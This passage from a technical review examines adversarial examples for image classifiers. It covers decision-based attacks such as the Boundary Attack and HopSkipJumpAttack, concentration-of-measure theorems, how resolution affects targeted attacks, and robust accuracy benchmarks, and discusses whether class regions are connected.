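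| PGD | 91.8 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 97.0 |
| DeepFool | 91.4 | 86.1 | 86.8 | 89.2 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 93.7 | 86.8 | 92.9 | 89.0 |

DeepFool repeatedly estimates where the nearest class boundary is and steps across it. Vrabel and colleagues state that their barrier detector beats the others on the two more advanced attacks, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's. It does in three of the four cases, the exception being DeepFool on CIFAR-100, where an older detector is more accurate. The barrier detector is at some disadvantage in this comparison because it uses a single classifier for all five attacks, while the others are tuned to each attack.

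All five attacks in the benchmark are untargeted. Vrabel and colleagues suggest that the results are uneven because three of them only push an image away from its true class, whereas DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack also steer it toward a particular wrong class, which produces a more distinct barrier. This explanation fits the detector's very weak result on the fast gradient sign method. It fits PGD less well, because PGD has the same kind of objective and the detector still catches over 90 percent of its images on CIFAR-10.

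The detector checks only the straight line from an input to a reference photograph, so its success is consistent with connected class regions. It works if the loss is high along that line, even when an indirect path with low loss joins the two images. The benchmark also doesn't include an attacker who knows about the detector. Such an attacker could add the loss along the line to the attack's objective and search for an adversarial example with a lower barrier.

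### Searches that start in the target class

The paths so far begin with an adversarial example already made from the source photograph. Some attacks work in the opposite direction, starting from a real photograph of a goose and gradually changing it until it is close to the dog photograph. These attacks may trace a path through the "goose" region as a by-product.

*Label-only* or *decision-based* attacks are used against classifiers that return only a label. The attacker can't calculate a gradient, and random changes to a dog photograph will almost never make the classifier label it "goose". Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *GuidedRay* that many targeted attacks of this kind therefore start with an input that the network already assigns to the target class and then move it closer to the source photograph.

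The best known is the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced. In its targeted form, it repeats these steps:

1. Start from any image with the target label, such as a real goose.
2. Make a small random change, and adjust it so that the distance to the dog stays the same.
3. Move the result slightly closer to the dog.
4. Keep the new image if the network labels it "goose", and otherwise return to the previous one.

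The attack adjusts the size of both moves. If far fewer than half of the sideways moves keep the label, it makes them smaller, because the boundary is too curved for steps of that size. It stops when it can no longer move toward the dog.

The attack accepts only images that the network labels "goose", so a successful run produces a chain of "goose" images from a real goose to a point near the dog. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) measured how close the chain gets. On CIFAR-10, after 20,000 queries, the median L2 distance to the source image was 0.59 for a ResNet and 0.35 for a DenseNet. Both are well below 1.74, the L2 distance from the centre of the usual L∞ ball to its corners.

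On ImageNet, the Boundary Attack was still at a median distance of 40.9 after the same number of queries, whereas Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack, which uses the network's gradients, reaches an average distance of 0.96. The chain therefore comes near the source photograph on CIFAR-10 but covers only part of the distance on ImageNet.

The attack never checks the label between one accepted image and the next, so the chain of accepted images doesn't show that a continuous path stays within the class region. Brendel and colleagues didn't need that check because they wanted to fool classifiers. Anyone testing connectedness could add it by sampling points along each step, as Fawzi and colleagues did with their segments.

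Faster attacks leave chains with longer gaps between checked points. HopSkipJumpAttack took longer steps than the Boundary Attack and, with 20,000 queries on ImageNet, reached a median distance of 10.9 from the source image, about a quarter of the Boundary Attack's distance. In each round, it uses the labels of many slightly altered images to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, steps that way into the target region, and then runs a binary search along the line toward the source. Along this path, it checks only the end of the step and the points that the binary search visits.

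A binary search can skip over a gap in the "goose" region. Suppose the labels on the line from the goose side to the dog run "goose", "dog", "goose", "dog". If the first point the search checks lies in the second "goose" stretch, the search continues from there and never checks the first "dog" stretch. The image it returns may lie in a different piece of the "goose" region from the photograph it started with.

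qFool, an attack by Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, has the same weakness. It relies on another finding by Fawzi and colleagues, that the boundary near an adversarial example is flat in most directions, which makes its orientation easier to estimate. For targeted attacks, Liu and colleagues note that the source and the target image are too far apart to treat the boundary between them as flat. qFool therefore re-estimates the boundary's direction at a series of points. But it chooses its starting point as the target-class input closest to the source on the straight line. If the line leaves the "goose" region and enters it again near the dog, qFool begins on the near side of the gap, and nothing in its search connects that point to the real goose.

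Failed runs are hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues warn that HopSkipJumpAttack may get stuck in a bad local minimum when it starts from an arbitrary image of the target class. A step-by-step search would stop far from the dog image if the nearby part of the "goose" region were disconnected from the part where the search began, but it would also stop there if it got stuck in a local minimum within a single connected region.

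Even a perfect chain is evidence on a slightly different question from the one Fawzi and colleagues asked. The attack determines where the chain ends, so the chain shows that *some* adversarial example near the dog connects to a real goose. An example that PGD finds by starting from the dog could lie in a separate piece of the goose region within the same norm ball.

GuidedRay also uses images of the target class, but it provides no chain. It compares the source with a reference photograph value by value and records only whether the reference is brighter or darker. It then starts at the source and brightens or darkens every value by the same amount to match. On ImageNet, 10.1 percent of the directions found this way reached the target class at some distance from the source, against 0.5 percent of directions taken from photographs of other classes.

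The network may classify these images as a goose because the goose is still visible in them, which is a simpler explanation than the target region extending from real members of the class toward the source. At the largest change that Yuan and colleagues tested, every value is 0 or 1, depending on which photograph was brighter at that point. Such an image is a long way from the dog photograph, and the outline of the reference photograph can survive in it.

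### Curves between perturbations

Whether two adversarial examples in the same norm ball connect to each other is a more local question. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, examined it with curves in place of straight segments. They ran PGD twice on the same image from different random starting points, which gave two perturbations δ₁ and δ₂, and joined them with a quadratic Bézier curve:

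B(t) = (1 − t)² δ₁ + 2t(1 − t) δ_c + t² δ₂, for t from 0 to 1.

The control point δ_c bends the curve. It starts halfway between the two perturbations, so the curve is initially a straight line. An optimiser then moves it to make the attack as strong as possible along the whole curve. Any point that leaves the norm ball is projected back onto it. Kim and colleagues tested 50 points on each finished curve.

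On ImageNet, with a vision transformer and an L∞ budget of 4/255, every tested point on the curves fooled the network. Every tested point on the straight lines between the same kind of perturbations also fooled it, so the paths did not need to bend in this case.

Kim and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which one perturbation had to fool the network on two images at once. They made δ₁ for one image and δ₂ for the other. Only about a third of the points on straight lines between them fooled the network on both images, compared with about 99 percent on the optimised curves. With 50 points per curve, one failure is 2 percent of a curve, so an average of 99 percent could still mean that up to half of the curves contain a point that fails.

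Kim and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples lie on connected manifolds, or continuous surfaces, rather than at isolated points. Because their attacks are untargeted, this conclusion is about the union of all the wrong classes' regions, not the region of a single class. PGD and the curve optimiser both maximise the loss of the true class, and any wrong label counts as a success. Starting from a photograph of a cat, the label could change from "fox" to "dog" to "pillow" along the curve without counting as a failure.

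That union can be connected even when a single class region is not. Suppose the norm ball around a photograph of a cat contains two patches of "goose" with a band of "fox" between them. Every image on a path between the patches through the "fox" band is misclassified, but the path leaves the "goose" region. The tests also covered a narrow range of images. Each test used 25 cases, and the photographs all showed cats, except in the tests that paired a cat with a dog.

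The method could easily be adapted to minimise the cross-entropy toward "goose" along the curve and to require the label "goose" at every point checked. A successful curve would then suggest, though 50 points cannot prove, that two targeted examples in one ball belong to the same connected piece of the "goose" region. Connecting that piece to a real goose image would still require a path that leaves the ball.

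## The case that a small budget reaches every class

Some researchers argue that a small perturbation budget is enough to move nearly any photograph into any class region, because almost every point in a space with very many dimensions lies close to every region of reasonable size. If they are right, a small budget hardly restricts which labels an attack can produce.

### Concentration of measure

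The argument rests on *concentration of measure*, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. If a set fills half of such a space, nearly all of the other half lies close to it.

On a globe of radius 1, the points within 0.01 of the northern hemisphere, including the hemisphere itself, cover 50.5 percent of the surface. On a sphere of radius 1 in 150,528 dimensions, they cover more than 99.9 percent, according to a formula used in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018). The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so with 150,528 coordinates, a typical one has a magnitude of only about 0.0026. Nearly every point therefore lies close to the equator, whichever direction is called north. Of all sets that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere gains the least area when expanded by a given distance, so the points within 0.01 of any other such set cover at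 least as much of the sphere.

A similar rule holds for L2 distance in the cube that images fill. If a set fills at least half of the cube, the points farther than ε from it take up at most e^(−πε²) of the volume. That is 4.3 percent at a distance of 1 and less than four millionths at a distance of 2. This bound is the same in any number of dimensions, while typical distances in the cube grow with the dimension. Two random points in the cube of ImageNet-sized images are about 158 apart, so 2 is very short by comparison.

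A classifier divides the cube into class regions. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises earlier theorists' conclusion that dividing a sphere, ball or cube into a few sets of non-negligible volume leaves most points with a close neighbour in a different set, whatever shape the sets have.

### From volumes to images

Shafahi and colleagues turned this rule into a theorem about untargeted attacks. Suppose the "dog" region fills less than half of the cube. All the other regions together then fill more than half, so at most e^(−πε²) of the cube is farther than ε from all of them. Images of dogs are not spread evenly over the cube, so the theorem includes a number U, the highest density of dog images anywhere relative to an even spread. A random dog image is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example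 within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

(The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct.)

The theorem gives a much weaker guarantee for L∞ budgets. If a region is the half of the cube where the first value is at most ½, an L∞ budget of 8/255 can raise that value by only 0.031, so the points within reach of the region fill 53.1 percent of the cube, in any number of dimensions. The theorem's underlying inequality guarantees at least 53.1 percent for any region that fills half the cube, so this bound can't be improved without further assumptions about the shape of the regions. The inequality is more informative for small source regions. If "dog" fills a thousandth of the cube, at least 23 percent of that region lies within 8/255 of another class, compared with at least 6 percent if it fills half.

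### Extending the theorem to a chosen class

The "goose" region may fill far less than half of the cube, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues solve this by enlarging the region in two stages:

1. Assume that every class region fills at least a fraction V₀ of the cube, however many dimensions the cube has.
2. Add a margin of width ε₀ around the target region, wide enough for the enlarged region to fill half of the cube. A width just above √(ln(1/V₀)/π) is enough. If more than half of the cube were still uncovered, the points farther than ε₀ from the uncovered part would take up less than V₀, and the target region would not fit among them.
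3. Add a further margin of width ε. The enlarged region now covers all but e^(−πε²) of the cube.
4. Multiply the uncovered volume by U to bound the probability that an image of the source class lies in it.

An attacker can therefore reach the target class within an L2 distance of ε + ε₀, with probability at least 1 − U · e^(−πε²). Choosing the class adds ε₀ to the distance, and ε₀ doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. With 15 regions of equal volume, V₀ is 1/15 and ε₀ is 0.93.

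Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues state the result as a mean square change per value, γ = ε²/n for an image with n values. Choosing the class multiplies γ by

(1 + √(ln(1/V₀)/(πnγ)))².

For V₀ = 1/15 and γ = 10⁻⁵, the factor falls quickly with resolution:

| Resolution | Values per image | ε | ε + ε₀ | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 0.35 | 1.28 | 13.3 |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 0.70 | 1.63 | 5.4 |
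| 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 1.40 | 2.33 | 2.8 |
| 400 × 400 | 480,000 | 2.19 | 3.12 | 2.0 |

Their final formula has a 2 in front of the square root, which raises the factor to 39.7 at the lowest resolution and 3.4 at the highest. The proof works with a smaller constant, and the factor tends to 1 as n grows with either constant.

The probability also depends on resolution. Even for images spread evenly over the cube (U = 1), the guarantee at γ = 10⁻⁵ covers only 32 percent of images at 64 × 64, but all except about three in ten million at 400 × 400.

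The assumption about V₀ is less demanding than it looks, because the theorem depends on V₀ only through the square root of its logarithm. At ImageNet size, even if a region filled only 10⁻¹⁵⁰ of the cube, more than 99.9 percent of the cube would lie within an L2 distance of 12.2 of that region. This is the distance from the centre of the L∞ ball of radius 8/255 to its corners. But nearly all of those points look like static, and the theorem applies to photographs only through U.

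### Why the guarantee is empty for photographs

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues raise this objection to their own theorem. If all images of a class lie in a set of volume v, then U is at least 1/v, so a tiny v makes the probability bound worthless.

They estimated v for three collections of images. For each class, they drew the smallest box around its images, with sides along the directions in which those images vary most. They then computed λ = −ln(v)/n, with the box's volume as v, so e^(−λ) is the typical length of a side. For 15 kinds of vegetable seed, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the typical side shrank from 0.45 to 0.05.

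With U = e^(λn), the theorem guarantees nothing unless γ is at least about λ/π. The smallest λ reported for any class is 0.66, for photographs of pizza at 32 × 32. A guarantee for that class would require a root-mean-square change of 0.46 per value, more than the 0.3 assumed earlier for the difference between the dog and the goose. Real attacks in the paper's experiments typically needed a γ between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and at those sizes the theorem gives only a negative lower bound on the probability.

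The boxes are rough estimates. Measuring a volume in n dimensions takes more than n images, so the researchers made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred or a few thousand originals. They treat these copies as a way to compute the volume, not as a fair sample of the class. The true volumes may be much larger, but λ would have to drop from 0.66 to about 0.0003 to restore the guarantee.

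The same measurement weakens the case for V₀. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reason that an accurate classifier must give each class a non-negligible share of the cube. But if the photographs of a class occupy almost no volume, a classifier can label them all correctly with a tiny region. V₀ then depends on how the network labels static, which accuracy on photographs doesn't constrain.

An empty guarantee doesn't show that photographs are safe. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a theorem by Pal and colleagues that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is confined to an exponentially small volume. This condition isn't sufficient, because the classes must also be far enough apart. The relevant quantity is the concentration of the images themselves, not of the uniform cube. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) explain in *Improved Estimation of Concentration* that this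 quantity sets an upper limit on the robustness of every possible classifier for the data.

### What 192 networks showed

Since the theory was inconclusive, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues turned to experiments. They used three collections:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 artificial images, and the network has to name which of ten image generators produced each one.

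They shrank every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so the content stayed the same but the largest version had 39 times as many values as the smallest. At each resolution they trained a MobileNet, an EfficientNet, a ResNet-50, and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a vision transformer. They made four versions of each: one undefended, one adversarially trained, one with JPEG compression applied to the input, and one with denoising applied to the input. This made 64 networks per collection.

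The attack was PGD with an L2 budget of 1,000. The cube's diagonal is at most 693, so the budget did not limit the search. The search took small steps and stopped at the first success, which gives an upper estimate of the distance to the nearest other class, or to the target class in the targeted version. The figure recorded for each network was the mean square change that was enough for the attack to succeed on 90 percent of the images.

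The comparison uses the network that was hardest to attack at each resolution. From 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, the change needed to fool the network fell about 6-fold on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and more than 20-fold on ResynthDB. Targeted attacks also became easier, and no pair of source and target classes proved impractical to attack.

This is how many times larger the mean square change was for a targeted attack than for an untargeted one:

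| Collection | Target class | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| VegSeed | hardest | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| Food-30 | average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food-30 | hardest | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB | average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| ResynthDB | hardest | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

The square roots of these figures give the increase in distance. Targeted attacks moved the input 1.5 to 2 times as far as untargeted ones on average, and at most about 2.5 times as far for the hardest target. For these networks, then, an attacker needs a similar budget to cause a particular mistake as to cause some mistake.

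The evidence that the ratio shrinks toward 1 is weaker. The ratio rises between 256 and 400 pixels in five of the six rows, and on ResynthDB it ends higher than it began. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute this to numerical fluctuations, because the perturbations there are extremely small. A change of network may also contribute, since the hardest ResynthDB network to attack was an adversarially trained EfficientNet at 256 × 256 and CLIP with JPEG compression at 400 × 400.

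### Closer per value, farther in total

The meaning of "easier to reach" depends on how distance is measured. On Food-30, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the hardest network to attack at all four resolutions, so its figures allow a clean comparison. Multiplying the mean square change by the number of values and taking the square root gives the L2 distance.

| Resolution | Untargeted, mean square | Untargeted, L2 | Targeted, mean square | Targeted, L2 | Extra L2 for choosing the class |
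|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.97 | 1.12 × 10⁻³ | 3.71 | 1.74 |
| 128 × 128 | 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.71 | 4.72 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.82 | 2.11 |
| 256 × 256 | 8.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.12 | 2.53 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| 400 × 400 | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.22 | 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.46 | 3.24 |

As resolution increases, the attacker needs a smaller change per value but a larger total L2 distance. With a fixed per-value budget, such as 8/255, the attacker therefore reaches more classes at higher resolution. With a fixed L2 budget of 4, the attacker would reach an average target class for most images at 64 × 64 but for fewer images at 400 × 400.

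The last column also provides a check on the theorem, under which choosing a class adds a constant L2 distance, equal to 1.04 for 30 regions of equal volume. The measured added distance on Food-30 is higher and nearly doubles. It varies between 1.8 and 2.7 on VegSeed and between 0.7 and 1.2 on ResynthDB, without a steady trend. The agreement that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues find between theory and experiment is due in good part to their choice of measure, since dividing by a rapidly growing number of values makes even a growing distance look smaller.

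### Whether dimension itself is responsible

Shafahi and colleagues argue that higher resolution does not in itself make classifiers more vulnerable. They imagine replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a block of b × b identical pixels, which adds dimensions but no information. They prove that if every classifier of the small digits is vulnerable at an L2 distance of ε, then every classifier of the large ones is vulnerable at bε, and vice versa. The mean square change per pixel is the same in both cases, so the best possible robustness per pixel doesn't depend on resolution.

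Their experiments agreed for adversarially trained networks, where doubling the side of the image roughly doubled the L2 distance an attack needed. Ordinary networks became easier to fool as the digits grew, which Shafahi and colleagues attributed to weak training. They also compared CIFAR-10 with digits enlarged to 56 × 56. Both tasks have ten classes and about 3,100 dimensions, but CIFAR-10 was far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They concluded that the variety of the images matters more than the number of pixels.

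Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider enlarged digits too simple to settle the question, but half of the proof also applies to photographs. A network for 256 × 256 images could average each block of 4 × 4 pixels and pass the result to the 64 × 64 network. Averaging never increases the mean square change, so an attacker would need a mean square change of about 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ to fool this combination on Food-30. The most robust 256 × 256 network was fooled at 8.65 × 10⁻⁵. Higher resolution therefore didn't force that loss of robustness, although averaging discards detail and may reduce accuracy.

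The adversarial training may explain part of the decline. It used 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If each step had that length in L2, as is usual in such attacks, the training examples moved an L2 distance of at most 2 from the original images. That is a root-mean-square change of 4.6 brightness levels out of 255 at 64 × 64, but only 0.7 at 400 × 400. The training can't explain all of the decline, because the undefended ResNet-50 also became nearly eight times easier to fool on Food-30, measured by mean square change.

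More pixels also give the attacker more freedom. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) enlarged CIFAR images to 384 × 384 for systems that detect unfamiliar kinds of image. Attacks that could change the enlarged pixels individually did more damage than attacks limited to the original 32 × 32 pixels. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) offers a related explanation, linking vulnerability to the gap between the number of pixels and the number of independent ways in which the images vary. Enlarging photographs of dogs and churches widens this gap because it increases only the number of pixels.

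In other experiments, higher resolution did not always help the attacker. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, tested the same adversarially trained networks at several resolutions. Robust accuracy under L∞ attacks rose with resolution up to a point, and one network did best at 256 × 256. Under L2 attacks with a constant budget per pixel, the gains were marginal. At larger L∞ budgets, higher resolution helped the attacker more. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports a similar reversal for defended networks, which were more robust on larger images at small budgets but lost accuracy faster on them as the budget grew. A claim that more dimensions make every class easier to reach therefore needs to specify the norm, budget and training method.

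### How many labels lie near one image

In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) tested how many labels one perturbation can control. He looked for a single perturbation P that, when added to many images, makes the classifier assign each one a different chosen label.

He minimised the average cross-entropy toward all the targets together. He attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet labels, using CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 × 224. For sets of up to about 160 images, 200 search steps were enough to give every image its randomly chosen label. Images of pure noise were as easy to redirect as photographs, which fits the view that closeness to other classes is not special to photographs. Networks trained on shuffled labels were easier to attack, and groups of networks that pooled their outputs were harder to attack.

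Fort then estimated how many separate patches of high confidence surround one image. In his model, each of N patches around an image has a random label out of C. A perturbation that moves every image into some patch has probability C^(−n) of giving all n images their chosen labels, so finding one that does requires N to be at least about C^n. For n = 160 and C = 1,000, C^n is 10⁴⁸⁰. Fort gives the estimate only as an order of magnitude, with an exponent in the hundreds.

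This number doesn't count separate pieces of class regions. Suppose there are 160 images and two classes, and the label of image 1 depends only on whether P raises or lowers the first value, the label of image 2 only on the second, and so on. One perturbation can produce any of the 2¹⁶⁰ combinations of labels, so Fort's formula would put 2¹⁶⁰ patches around each image, but each image has only two regions near it, separated by one flat boundary. The experiment shows that the boundaries near different images run in different directions, which is easily possible in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

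Fort counted labels more directly, along a single line from an image. He found a perturbation P that turns a picture of a container ship into ten different chosen classes as an attacker adds P, 2P and so on up to 10P. With another perturbation, a picture of a bird became "nematode" at P and kept that label up to 160P. So a single direction from an image can pass through many class regions or stay in one for a long way.

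None of these results stayed within a standard budget. The shared perturbations had a smaller L∞ norm at higher resolution, but Fort describes them as still large compared with 8/255. A perturbation made for one image only has to change that image to one target class and can be smaller, so his results don't show how many classes a particular norm ball contains.

### Networks trained to resist

Adversarial training is the most direct test of whether a small budget must reach every class. On RobustBench, as in Yang and colleagues' test, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies no image correctly under an L∞ attack with a budget of about 8/255. The best adversarially trained networks do much better:

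| Images | Budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The two L∞ figures for the CIFAR collections come from RobustBench, and the other two come from Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026). Bunzel's figures may be slightly too high, because both belong to networks with an added component called MeanSparse, and stronger attacks lowered the robust accuracy of a similar CIFAR-10 network from 75.28 to 73.10 percent. On ImageNet, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports 60.1 percent for a ConvNeXt-L network and 49.7 percent for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 at the same budget.

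For almost three quarters of CIFAR-10 test images, the standard attacks find no wrong class within 8/255, and so no target class either. The attacks may have missed some adversarial examples, but these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a small budget reaches every class in every network. For the remaining images, at least one wrong class is within reach, but the tests don't show how many of the nine are.

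The L2 figure also shows that photographs are far from evenly spread over the cube. If CIFAR-10 images were evenly spread, Shafahi and colleagues' theorem would imply that at least 85 percent of the images in nearly every class are misclassified or vulnerable at a distance of 0.5. The measured share is about 13 percent.

Robustness reduces ordinary accuracy. Bunzel finds that the most robust ImageNet network is 12.2 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary one. Further gains in robustness also require large amounts of data and computation. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), the best CIFAR-10 result required 300 million generated training images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A trend fitted to such networks levels off near 90 percent robust accuracy, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many.

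## Why confidence drops on the straight line: budget, search objective or path

Balasubramanian and colleagues found near-zero confidence on the straight line between a real image and a targeted adversarial example of the same class. Fawzi and colleagues found a path inside the class region for every such pair they tried. Both results can be true because the experiments differ in whether the path may bend, whether it must preserve confidence or only the label, how the attack limits the perturbation, and which adversarial example the search returns. The table also includes Level Set Traversal (LST) and the two GoogLeNet experiments by Vrabel and colleagues.

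| Experiment | Path | Measure | Limit on the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, ResNet-50 | straight | confidence | norm budget of unpublished size | median confidence falls to near zero |
| LST, ResNet-50 | straight | confidence | no overall limit | median confidence stays near 1 |
| Barrier measurement, GoogLeNet | straight | loss | light penalty | median peak loss of 5.99 |
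| Barrier repair, GoogLeNet | bent | loss below about 0.001 | light penalty | a path in every example tried |
| Path search, CaffeNet | bent | label | smallest change that works | a path for all 1,000 pairs |

### The path and the criterion

The GoogLeNet experiments show the effect of the path most clearly, because the network and the type of attack stay the same. The straight line between the altered revolver image and a real golf ball image crosses a high loss barrier, but a path that is allowed to bend avoids it.

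The LST lines are also straight, but their median confidence stays near 1, so straightness alone doesn't produce the valley. Bending the path to the same adversarial example can remove the valley, as can following a straight path to a different one.

Whether the test uses confidence or the label explains little of the disagreement. Where confidence is near zero, a label-only test would almost certainly fail too, and the strictest requirement in the table, a loss below 0.001, was met. The choice of test matters more for lines between ordinary photographs, where confidence often falls to a level at which the label may or may not change.

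### The missing baseline

Balasubramanian and colleagues compared lines to attacked images with lines to LST outputs. They did not plot lines between two real photographs of the same class, which would show how much of the drop in confidence occurs without an attack. Some drop is likely, since class regions are not convex. Even on MNIST's handwritten digits, *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports that some straight lines between a training image and a test image of the same class cross several class regions.

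As a baseline, Vrabel and colleagues measured confidence along the straight line between two real images. The median lowest confidence was 0.17, compared with 0.0025 between a real image and an adversarial one.

Vrabel and colleagues take the lowest confidence on each line and then the median over all lines, while Balasubramanian and colleagues take the median at each position. A line's confidence at any position is at least as high as its lowest confidence, so the second method would have given a curve that never fell below 0.17 for the real pairs from the GoogLeNet study. A valley near zero is deeper than that, so ordinary non-convexity probably doesn't account for it, provided that ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet behave alike in this respect.

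The definition of a barrier affects how much of the dip remains after allowing for badly classified end images. Researchers studying network weights usually define a loss barrier as the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of its two ends (*BUMP*, 2026). This definition assumes that the two ends have roughly equal losses. If their losses are instead 0.1 and 2.5, and the peak is 2.6, the barrier is 1.3, even though the peak is only 0.1 above the loss of the worse end.

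Vrabel and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the loss at the less confident end. On lines between two real examples, the median rise in loss is 0.47, which means confidence falls to 63 percent of its value at that end. On lines to an adversarial example, the median rise is 5.30, which means confidence falls to 0.5 percent of that value.

Label-based tests, such as Fawzi and colleagues' random mixtures, also suggest that blends of real images with the same label often keep that label. Swaminathan and Akgün blended sets of four CIFAR-100 images that shared a label, and trained networks assigned that label to 82 percent of the points they checked. In randomly initialised networks, adjusted to stop one class from dominating, the figure was 7 percent.

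### Why one end of the line matters so much

With g, x and δ again standing for the real goose, the dog photograph and the perturbation, a point on the line between g and the attacked dog is

λg + (1 − λ)(x + δ) = [λg + (1 − λ)x] + (1 − λ)δ.

The part in square brackets is a cross-fade of the two unaltered photographs. The perturbation is added to it at reduced strength, half strength at the midpoint, for example. Confidence stays high along the whole line only if the same δ, scaled down this way, makes the classifier label every cross-fade "goose".

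A standard attack optimises δ only for λ = 0. Its objective contains neither g nor any of the cross-fades, so it doesn't favour a perturbation that also works on the rest of the line.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. The goose is at (0, 0), the dog is at (10, 0), and the L2 budget is 1. The network labels a disc of radius 0.3 around the dog photograph "dog", the region with a first coordinate between 4 and 6 and a second coordinate below −0.2 "fox", and everything else "goose". In this example, its confidence in "goose" is 0.99 at (10, −1), the maximum in the ball around the dog photograph, and 0.95 at (10, 1).

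The standard attack returns (10, −1), because the loss is lowest there. The straight line from the goose to this point passes through (5, −0.5), which the model classifies as "fox". The straight line to (10, 1) passes through (5, 0.5) and stays in "goose" all the way. A bent path from (0, 0) to (6, 0) and then to (10, −1) also avoids the "fox" area.

The budget separately limits which points the attack can reach. At 0.25, the ball contains no "goose" points, so the attack fails. At 1, it contains both a "goose" point with a clear line and one without, and the objective determines which of them the attack returns. If confidence keeps rising in the downward direction, a larger budget only moves the result further down, and the line still crosses "fox".

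### How close LST comes to the other photograph

The output of an LST run from the goose to the dog looks like the dog photograph, but the model labels it "goose", so it differs from a targeted adversarial example only in how it was made. Its distance from the dog photograph is the smallest budget that would allow an attack to return it.

Balasubramanian and colleagues report these distances to measure how closely the outputs resemble their destination images. The last column gives L2 distances, which are their root-mean-square (RMS) figures multiplied by √150,528.

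| Network | Mean L∞ distance | In brightness steps of 1/255 | Mean RMS distance | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 0.046 | 12 | 0.008 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.746 | 190 | 0.029 | 11 |
| DeiT-S, normal | 0.116 | 30 | 0.011 | 4.3 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.821 | 209 | 0.046 | 18 |

For the normal ResNet-50, the average LST output is within about 12/255 of a photograph from another class. A small ball around the dog photograph therefore typically contains a point connected to the goose by a straight line along which confidence stays high. This is an inference from the published tables, since nobody has run a budgeted attack and LST on the same pairs and compared the results point by point.

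The distances have a standard deviation of 0.020 across pairs. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the mean and standard deviation imply that at least 41 percent of the outputs are within 16/255 of their destination and at least 94 percent within 32/255. The tables do not show whether the closest outputs also have the most confident lines.

The distances are upper bounds, because LST could have moved closer to the destination. Each iteration removes at most about one percent of the remaining difference, so 100 iterations can shrink the distance by a factor of about 2.7. In a test on 500 images, the RMS distance was 0.141 after 100 iterations, 0.052 after 200, 0.019 after 300 and 0.008 after 400. LST was therefore moving at almost its maximum speed for most of the run, with no sign that the edge of the region was slowing it. With a step size five times larger, the mean L∞ distance fell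 to 0.040, or about 10/255, and average confidence on the straight lines rose from 0.960 to 0.985.

An L∞ attack is likely to return a very different point from the LST output, though in the same neighbourhood. In a simple linear case, *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) places the optimal adversarial example at a corner of the L∞ ball. For deep networks, the optimum can also lie inside the ball. In L2 distance, a corner of the ball of radius 8/255 is 12.2 from the original photograph, while the average LST output is 3.1 from the photograph. If the attack returned a corner, the two points would be at least 9 apart, although both look like the same dog.

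### What the budget rules out

The attack in the 2023 experiment could have reached the LST output only if that output was within its budget, which is unpublished. With an L∞ budget of 16/255, the average output would be inside the ball. With 8/255, its distance from the center would be about 1.5 times the radius, and with 4/255, about three times. If the budget was in L2, the average output would be inside any ball with a radius above about 3.1.

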